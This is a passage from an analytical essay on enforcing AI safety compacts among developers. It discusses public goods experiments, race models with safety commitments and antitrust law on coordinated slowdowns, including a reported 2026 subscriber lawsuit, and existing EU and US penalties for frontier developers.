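| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest organization worth having | 3 members | 2 members |
| Attempts that led to an organization | 43% | 61% |
| Organizations that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
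| Approval when three players were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Approval when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |

With a return of 0.4, students contributed an average of 10.6 points in groups that could form organizations and 5.0 in groups that couldn't. With the higher return, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Kosfeld and his colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of earning less than a free-rider. In the model they use, each player's payoff is reduced by the average amount by which others are ahead, multiplied by a weight *k*. In a compact of four developers, the one outsider earns 20 units more than each member. Averaged over the outsider and the other three members, that gap is 5 units, so a member values its 24 units at 24 − 5*k*. If *k* exceeds 0.8, the member would rather have no compact.

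Some students may have had a more practical motive. They would meet the same people again, so rejecting an organization of three could pressure the fourth player to join next time. With a return of 0.4, they also lost little by rejecting it. Three members would have ended with 23.3 points each, while students without an organization contributed enough voluntarily to end with about 22.5. But with a return of 0.65, students lost almost 5 points on average by rejecting, and groups still rejected most organizations of three.

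AI companies also have reason to mind a rival's gains, so they might behave in the same way. If the outsider expects this, the threat to abandon an incomplete compact becomes credible. But the compact may then not form at all, as happened in more than half the attempts with the lower return.

The Accord's six signatories went ahead even though developers such as Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai stayed outside. This doesn't show that the six would accept a penalty while others stayed out, because outsiders gain much less of an advantage when the promise carries no penalty.

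### Treaties that attract many members and achieve little

Governments face the same choice when they negotiate environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) assumed that countries join and comply with such treaties only when it is in their interest. He concluded that the treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

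The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the limit is below three for some problems and at least 200 for others. However, countries gain the least from cooperating on the problems that allow many members.

The public goods game shows a similar pattern if there are twenty developers instead of five and enforcement costs nothing.

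| | Return of 0.3 | Return of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a stable compact | 4 | 17 |
| Each member ends with | 24 | 20.4 |
| Each outsider ends with | 44 | 40.4 |
| Each would end with if all twenty joined | 120 | 24 |

When the return is high, four of the 20 developers are enough to make a compact worthwhile, so the other 16 can safely stay outside. When the return is low, 17 have to join before any of them gains, and each then gains only 0.4 units. A long list of signatories can therefore be a sign that the agreement requires very little of them.

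Critics of strict agreements also argue that demanding terms drive members away. *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013) tests this claim on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not.

This result is encouraging for penalty rules, but less so for the precise duties needed to apply them. The evidence is also indirect, because governments choose clauses they think they can accept, and few environmental treaties threaten a loss as heavy as the fines that would deter a leading AI company. The result therefore applies better to an agreement with inspections and modest penalties than to one that could take away a developer's right to train models.

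### A race in which safety does not always pay

In the public goods game, the group gains whenever another developer contributes, so the ideal compact includes everyone. In a race, however, the drawbacks of safety measures may outweigh their benefits, and a penalty that applies to everyone can do harm. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues examined this possibility in a two-developer model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021).

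In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs 1 unit and moves the developer one step forward. Unsafe play is free and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, or half if both arrive together. The developers also divide 4 units of ordinary income per round in proportion to their speed. With probability *r*, a winner that has always played unsafe suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

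The model measures payoffs per round, so the prize is worth more to a developer that finishes sooner. Let *V* be the prize divided by the 100 rounds that a safe developer needs. The ordinary income and the cost of safety are small by comparison, so they can be left out of a first calculation:

- Two safe developers earn *V*/2 each.
- A safe developer that races against an unsafe one earns nothing, and the unsafe one earns (1 − *r*)*sV*.
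- Two unsafe developers earn (1 − *r*)*sV*/2 each.

The two developers do better together by playing safe if *V*/2 is greater than (1 − *r*)*sV*/2, which means that

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Which behaviour spreads is a separate matter. Han and his colleagues imagine a large population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe play has the advantage if it earns more against an opponent that is equally likely to play safe or unsafe. This requires *V*/2 to exceed (1 − *r*)(*sV* + *sV*/2), so

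*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* at 1.5, the two boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe play is better for the pair and spreads. Above 0.78, safe play is better for the pair and spreads. Between the two, safe play is better for the pair, but unsafe play spreads. The table gives the payoffs per round, including the small terms.

| Probability of disaster | Two safe developers, each | Unsafe against safe | Two unsafe developers, each |
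|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 137.2 | 69.3 |
| 50% | 51 | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

A penalty is not always necessary, even in the middle zone. When the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67, a developer does better by playing safe if it is sure its rival will do the same. Reliable inspections might therefore be enough between 0.67 and 0.78.

### Punishing only those who promised

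A penalty in this model slows the offender down. Han and colleagues (2020) give reporting misconduct to the authorities and refusing to collaborate as examples. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher, and how much it does so can decide who wins the race. Suppose punishment reduces an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the punisher slows from 1 to 0.7, it overtakes the offender and wins. If the punisher stops completely, the offender still wins, but takes 198 rounds instead of 67.

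When punishment is effective, places little burden on the punisher and applies to all unsafe play, developers learn to play safe even where the risk is low. With a 10 percent probability of disaster, each developer earns 51 per round instead of 69.3, about a quarter less. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing unsafe play only when the risk is high, but people often learn how dangerous a new technology is only after it is in wide use.

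Han and colleagues propose punishing only developers that have promised to play safe. Before the race, each of the two developers decides whether to promise, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. A developer that refuses can take risks without being punished. The model has five strategies, with the original abbreviations in brackets.

| Strategy | Promises safety? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
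| Enforcer (PS) | Yes | Plays safe if the rival has also promised, otherwise unsafe; punishes a rival that breaks its promise |
| Loyal member (AS-in) | Yes | Plays like the enforcer but never punishes |
| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Always plays unsafe |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | Always plays unsafe |
| Careful outsider (AS-out) | No | Always plays safe |

The loyal member is a second-order free-rider, since it leaves punishment to the enforcers.

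In the simulations, the most common type was open risk-takers when the risk was low, enforcers in the first part of the middle zone, and careful outsiders at higher risks. Developers thus mostly did what was best for the pair, without anyone having to measure the risk first.

An enforcer races against anyone who refuses to promise, so an open risk-taker gains no advantage over it. Two enforcers play safe with each other. When the probability of disaster is 50 percent, two enforcers earn about 51 each and two open risk-takers earn 38.5, so other developers copy the enforcers. At 10 percent, the risk-takers earn more, and developers copy them instead. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the offender, some cheats survive.

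Han and his colleagues also let an outside institution impose the penalty, which removes the need for enforcers, and the results were similar. A weaker penalty, which cut the offender's speed by only 0.5, caused less over-regulation when it applied to everyone but also did less to prevent unsafe play in the middle zone. A cheat with a speed of 1.5 would slow only to 1, the speed of its honest rival. The developers pay nothing for the institution in this model, so the comparison does not show whether a funded body would be worth its fees.

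### How well the model fits AI developers

The model's result depends heavily on each race having only two developers. An enforcer can then race against a developer that refuses to commit without affecting anyone else. If four of five developers have promised to play safe, they can't race against the fifth and remain safe towards one another. They can stay safe and probably lose the prize, or they can all start racing. The second response works like a minimum participation rule of five and is just as hard to make credible.

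More competitors also increase the temptation to cheat. In a race among *N* developers that all play safe, each expects 1/*N* of the prize. Ignoring the small terms again, a developer gains by switching to unsafe play unless the probability of disaster is at least 1 − 1/(*Ns*). With *s* at 1.5, this threshold is 0.67 for two developers and 0.87 for five. Han and colleagues expect their general conclusions to hold for larger groups but leave commitments among more than two developers to future work.

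The low-risk zone depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and risk losing it, so their main advantage is finishing in 67 rounds instead of 100. That matters if they can use the saved time to earn another prize. If the race happens only once and they care about total earnings, unsafe play is better for the pair only when the probability of disaster is below 1 percent, so over-regulation is a much smaller concern.

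A more serious problem is that, in the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss dangers that would harm far more people, including AI systems that take power from humans and wars to stop a rival's AI project. They argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests.

Harm to the public can be added to the model. If a disaster costs outsiders *d* times the value of the prize, safe play is better for society whenever

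*r* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *d*).

With *s* at 1.5 and no harm to outsiders, the boundary is 0.33, as before. It falls to 0.17 if the harm equals the prize, and to about 0.03 if the harm is nine times the prize. The developers' own payoffs don't change, so they still prefer unsafe play up to 0.33. If the risk is 10 percent and the harm is nine times the prize, they would refuse to promise and race openly, and the rule would not punish them even though society would lose. Punishing only broken promises therefore protects useful risk-taking well but does little for people outside the agreement.

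Learning by imitation is another doubtful assumption. The model has a population of 100 developers who meet repeatedly and can see which strategies do best. In practice, there are only a few frontier developers, and they plan ahead. If one race decides the market, the losers won't get a chance to copy the winner.

An experiment suggests that the history of a race matters more than it does in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants in two-player races. Unsafe play was faster but could raise a winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the study's preregistered predictions, participants played unsafe about equally often when the maximum was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general attitudes to risk did not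 predict their choices.

When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would next play unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings were exploratory, and participants could not make promises or punish anyone. Still, the results suggest that trailing developers may be the least willing to join a compact and that one breach could quickly lead to others.

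So far, the evidence on larger races comes from simulated players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play races with two to five companies. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of companies grew, and the patterns differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about real companies.

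### Leaving or suspending a promise

A penalty, however large, won't deter companies that can resign from the compact at any time and owe nothing. Such a company can withhold its 20 units, leave before the auditor reports the breach, and keep the full 44.

The members could require a notice period during which the duties and penalties still apply. If one developer announces that it will leave after the next round, the other four can plan to stop contributing when it leaves. The departing developer then ends with 30 in its last round as a member and 20 in each later round, so it gains nothing by leaving. But if the four continue without it, it ends with 44 in every later round, and the notice period has only delayed its gain. To prevent this, the minimum participation rule has to stay in force after the compact begins. Holding a member's deposit until the notice period ends would also make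 it harder to escape a fine.

Notice of withdrawal is useful only if the other members can respond in time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a country to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

An escape clause lets a member suspend a duty under stated conditions without leaving the agreement. Such clauses can make an agreement easier to join, and more countries tend to ratify treaties that have them. A moderate fine has a similar effect, since a developer that would gain 25 by breaching the agreement in an emergency can pay a fine of 15 and remain a member.

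Anthropic's policy on pausing shows how much a commitment depends on its conditions. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had made the original pledge on its own, with no agreed penalty, so it could change the pledge without anyone else's approval.

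The new condition addresses a real problem, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it would work badly as a clause in a compact, because at most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others. If five developers adopted it, at least four would always be free to continue, and all five would be if the leader's advantage were small.

A condition based on what rivals do would excuse fewer companies. Like the two countries in Gan's example, all five developers could agree to pause and to resume training only if another developer had kept training. This protects a company from being the only one to stop. But a single false finding could release all five from the pause.

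## Antitrust law and government policy

An agreement among five rivals to pause training and fine any member that continues would remind an antitrust lawyer of a cartel. Each member of a cartel gains by secretly selling more than its quota, but all of them gain if nobody does, so they need a way to catch and punish cheats. In the game with five developers, "contributing" could mean restricting output as easily as doing safety work. The important question is whether the extra 10 units per developer come from fewer accidents or from customers who pay the same price for a worse product. When competitors agree to produce less, US courts usually presume that the gain comes at customers' expense.

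### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main tests. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning judges condemn them without considering their possible benefits. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

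Both tests require an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, and customers who win receive three times their loss. Suppose 50 million subscribers prove that an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth $1 less per month for a year. They would receive $1.8 billion for a loss of $600 million. Each company in the agreement can be liable for the entire sum.

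Safety is a weak defence if it amounts to saying that competition is harmful. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers could defend joint testing by arguing that it improves their products. They would find it much harder to defend a pause by arguing that racing is dangerous, which is the main reason for a pause.

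The Supreme Court has also ruled on a private penalty system, run in the 1930s by the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of American dress designers. The Guild organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of its members' designs. It audited its members' books, ran its own tribunals and fined members who sold to blacklisted shops, so it had nearly every part of a collective sanction rule. In 1941 the Court upheld an FTC order against the boycott and objected that the Guild was acting as "an extra-governmental agency". The Court held that even if copying was itself wrongful, as the designers argued, this would not have entitled them to organise the boycott.

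### Why a penalty makes an agreement easier to prove

Plaintiffs often have to infer an agreement from how companies behave. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) describes a case in which buyers accuse three memory-chip makers of jointly restricting supply. The companies replied that each had made its own rational choices while watching the others. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let the case proceed because the alleged conduct looked more like "hawks flying in formation" than independent choices. But in 2022 an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of claims against the same companies over an earlier supply cut.

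Plaintiffs do not face this uncertainty when the penalty rule is written down. They can use the text to prove that the members agreed, and any fine to prove that the members carried out the agreement. The size of the fine may also be evidence. If the members chose a fine of 28 units because a company gains 14 units from a breach and the auditor catches half of all breaches, their calculation shows that they expected each company to move faster without the rule.

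An illegal agreement would still be illegal without a penalty, and a penalty adds little legal risk if the duty itself is harmless, such as a duty to report an escaped agent. The legal risk comes mainly from punishing a company for training or releasing models too soon. This may be one reason the Accord contains neither a limit on pace nor a penalty, though that is a guess.

Expelling a member also carries antitrust risk. In a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could probably exclude a firm from shared research with less legal risk than Nvidia and Google would face if they jointly denied it computing power.

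### Threat information and release dates

Sharing information about threats carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then created an antitrust exemption. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq argues that AI companies could similarly share model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques. It places discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the legal limit, because companies normally compete on them.

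Safety information and commercially sensitive information can be hard to separate. A developer that warns a competitor about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also reveals what the model can do and perhaps when it will go on sale. An outside auditor could pass on the warning without the developer's name, the sale date or the commercial details.

Felstead applies antitrust law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers then pause similar work until someone has investigated and put adequate safeguards in place. The scheme has four versions.

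| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Still resembles a joint limit on output, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

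Voluntary pausing is legally safe because the developers have promised one another nothing, but that also means they have no promise to enforce with a penalty. A pausing agreement could include a penalty but carries the most legal risk. Only a legal requirement to pause allows a strong penalty without an antitrust problem.

A recent case about hotel prices suggests that hiring a mutual auditor might not protect the developers from antitrust claims. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), an appeals court revived claims in July 2026 that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates by giving private data to the same pricing software. The court thought it important that each hotel allegedly knew its competitors were doing this too, and AI developers would certainly know that their rivals had signed the same contract with the auditor. A different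 appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier.

Agreements on pace can also reduce safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A compact that sets a minimum standard for safeguards should therefore make clear that members may exceed it.

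### Buist v. Anthropic

The first antitrust case about AI pacing began on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and seek triple damages and a court order to stop.

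The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. Musk shared the essay about an hour after it appeared, commenting "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly that day. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

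The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. If courts accept this argument, companies will have less reason to ask whether a safety agreement is legal before making one.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The law generally protects such requests, even when competitors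 make them together.

Two things look difficult for the plaintiffs to prove. The first is that the companies agreed to something, since "Dario is right" could be an opinion rather than a promise. The second is that the plaintiffs lost something. In a separate case this year, according to the Legal 500 update, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers may similarly struggle to prove that better models would have arrived sooner.

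So far the reported disputes have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move the claims against it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied the request to separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December the press had reported no ruling on whether there was an agreement or whether it was illegal.

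### The argument over a waiver

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety, which the government would not have to join. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but thought the companies could begin without an exemption. The industry's private requests may have gone further, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

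FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat, in business, is whatever protects a company from competitors. Regulation could keep new companies out, and an exemption could let existing ones stop competing with each other. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

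Other officials think existing law is adequate. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. These positions are still consistent with Amodei's worry, because Kanter was defending joint safety work, while the main legal danger comes from agreements to slow down.

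Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But his law firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against harm to competition, given the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers.

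The proposed solutions offer different degrees of protection. Congress can pass an exemption that blocks lawsuits by private plaintiffs as well as officials. Agencies can issue guidance on how they intend to apply the law, or a safe harbour describing conduct they do not plan to challenge. Neither prevents a lawsuit like the one by the four subscribers, although a judge may find the agency's reasoning persuasive. States may also act when federal officials don't. Twelve state attorneys general challenged the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. after the Justice Department declined to, and they obtained a settlement.

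Felstead would begin with existing laws. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example with 50 million subscribers, they would owe $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a fixed time and are open to outside review. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, based on the cybersecurity law.

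Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer does not bind the department later. A draft penalty rule would suit such a request because officials could read exactly what it punishes.

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were working on new ones, and in September Woodward said that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. On 3 December, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. They will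 look at monitoring, independent testing and limits on what systems may do without approval. This guidance could give companies a reason to keep good controls, but it does not cover what competitors may agree on. The new collaboration guidelines had apparently not appeared by 3 December.

### What a government could add

A government could approve a compact. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions as a subject for further study, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether the section could cover a long pause in AI training enforced by fines.

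The securities industry has a more permanent arrangement, in which most American brokers that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can fine, suspend or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from members that FINRA punishes. An AI version could let developers draft technical duties while officials approved the penalties. Membership would be compulsory, so developers could not stay outside the arrangement.

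Government approval does not excuse unfair procedures. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the exchange had violated antitrust law by giving the firms no notice or hearing, even though it regulated its members under federal supervision. If members of an AI compact cut off a firm because of a rumour, their legal defence would be even weaker, since no statute authorises them to regulate anyone.

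The companies could also write the duties and have a government enforce them. The FTC can already act against a company that deceives the public about its commitments, but it usually can't fine the company for a first deception. It first has to obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. A compact could speed this up if its members agreed from the start to legally binding orders containing their duties.

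A government can also write both the duties and the penalties itself instead of relying on a compact. The European Union and two American states have done this for some of the most powerful models.

### Fines that already exist

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models. The two main American laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both put their main duties on companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

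| Law | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the riskiest models also testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on new models; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
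| New York | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The company takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The state fines may be large enough to make a company file a routine report, since filing costs little. They are much too small to deter a company from hiding an incident that could lose it a major customer, unless prosecutors can count many separate violations.

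None of these laws requires all developers to pause together or limits how fast they may improve their models. In California, a company can be fined for violating its own safety framework, which makes a published promise a legal duty. But the company writes the framework, so to a large extent it still chooses its own exemption level. The European law sets more of the standard itself.

Even the European fine is tiny compared with the $600 billion it would take to deter a breach in the hypothetical race for $1 trillion. But the European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the company far more than the fine. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

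Europe also shows how a code and a public penalty can work together. Independent experts, advised by companies, researchers and civil society groups, drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and can be fined for breaking it.

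### Politics and enforcement

The Trump administration prefers companies to police themselves. Trump rejected calls for regulation after Amodei's essay and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Less than two weeks after subscribers sued four developers over voluntary coordination, he invited those developers to sign a voluntary accord, but gave them no immunity. The developers may reasonably conclude that the administration wants them to cooperate, but its approval is not a complete defence if their customers sue.

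The administration has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to intervene. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme. A developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. A daily fine is harder to treat as a fixed price for breaking the rules than a single payment is, but for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a year of fines at the minimum rate would come to less than 1 percent of revenue.

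States have passed laws while Congress debated, but with smaller penalties than legislators first proposed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill under which a first violation that caused serious harm could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing had cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in the law he signed a year later. New York's legislature approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, which were cut to $1 million and $3 million in negotiations with the governor. Members of a compact would be similarly tempted to lower the fine to win the last few signatures.

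Party affiliation doesn't reliably predict positions in these disputes. Ferguson, a Republican, and Khan, a Democrat, are both sceptical of an exemption. Hawley, a Republican, is closer in position to Blumenthal, a Democrat, than to Trump, a fellow Republican. Enforcement also depends on who holds office, because a new administration can withdraw guidance or choose not to enforce a law. The US may also put pressure on foreign governments, as when Trump threatened the European Union with trade measures in 2025 after it fined Google in an antitrust case.

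### Whether incumbents are shutting out their rivals

Critics of the waiver suspect that leading developers will write safety rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. That would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Leading developers may have a strong reason to do this. Suppose five developers share annual profits of $100 billion equally, so each makes $20 billion. If a sixth entered and took an equal share, each would make $16.7 billion. An audit rule that kept the sixth out would be worth $3.3 billion a year to each of the five, so each would willingly pay $50 million for audits that did nothing for safety. Their willingness to pay for a rule is therefore weak evidence that it improves safety.

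Companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. Plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. The steel makers claimed to be worried about fire safety, and some of their concerns may have been genuine, but the Supreme Court let a verdict against one of them stand in 1988.

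The reply is that a compact that binds only its members disadvantages them. In the game, the developer that stays outside ends with 44 units, while the four members end with 24 each. If the leading developers slow down, smaller rivals that may carry on get a chance to catch up. Embedded evaluators would also burden the companies that proposed them first. Capture becomes more plausible when members extend their rules to outsiders, either by lobbying for a law or by cutting outsiders off from chips, customers or essential information.

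Several design choices would help to answer the charge.

| Part of the rule | A version that favours incumbents | A version that answers the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Every developer, whatever its size | Only developers of models above a risk threshold |
| Cost of audits | The same fee for everyone | Fees that rise with revenue |
| Who sets the standards | The largest members | Independent experts, with public reasons |
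| Membership | Existing members may refuse applicants | Open to any company that accepts the duties |
| Where fines go | To competing members | To a fund for victims of accidents |
| Duration | Until the members decide otherwise | A fixed term, followed by outside review |

An independent auditor should also hold the commercial details, so that members never learn one another's prices or release dates. Following the right-hand column would make it easier to believe that the members wanted safety, but it would not make an agreement on pace legal.

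A compact that promises not to pressure outsiders can't remove the advantage they get from staying out, so companies will keep asking why they should join. Only a government can openly impose the same duties on everyone, and it has a stronger case for doing so if the incumbents did not write those duties alone.
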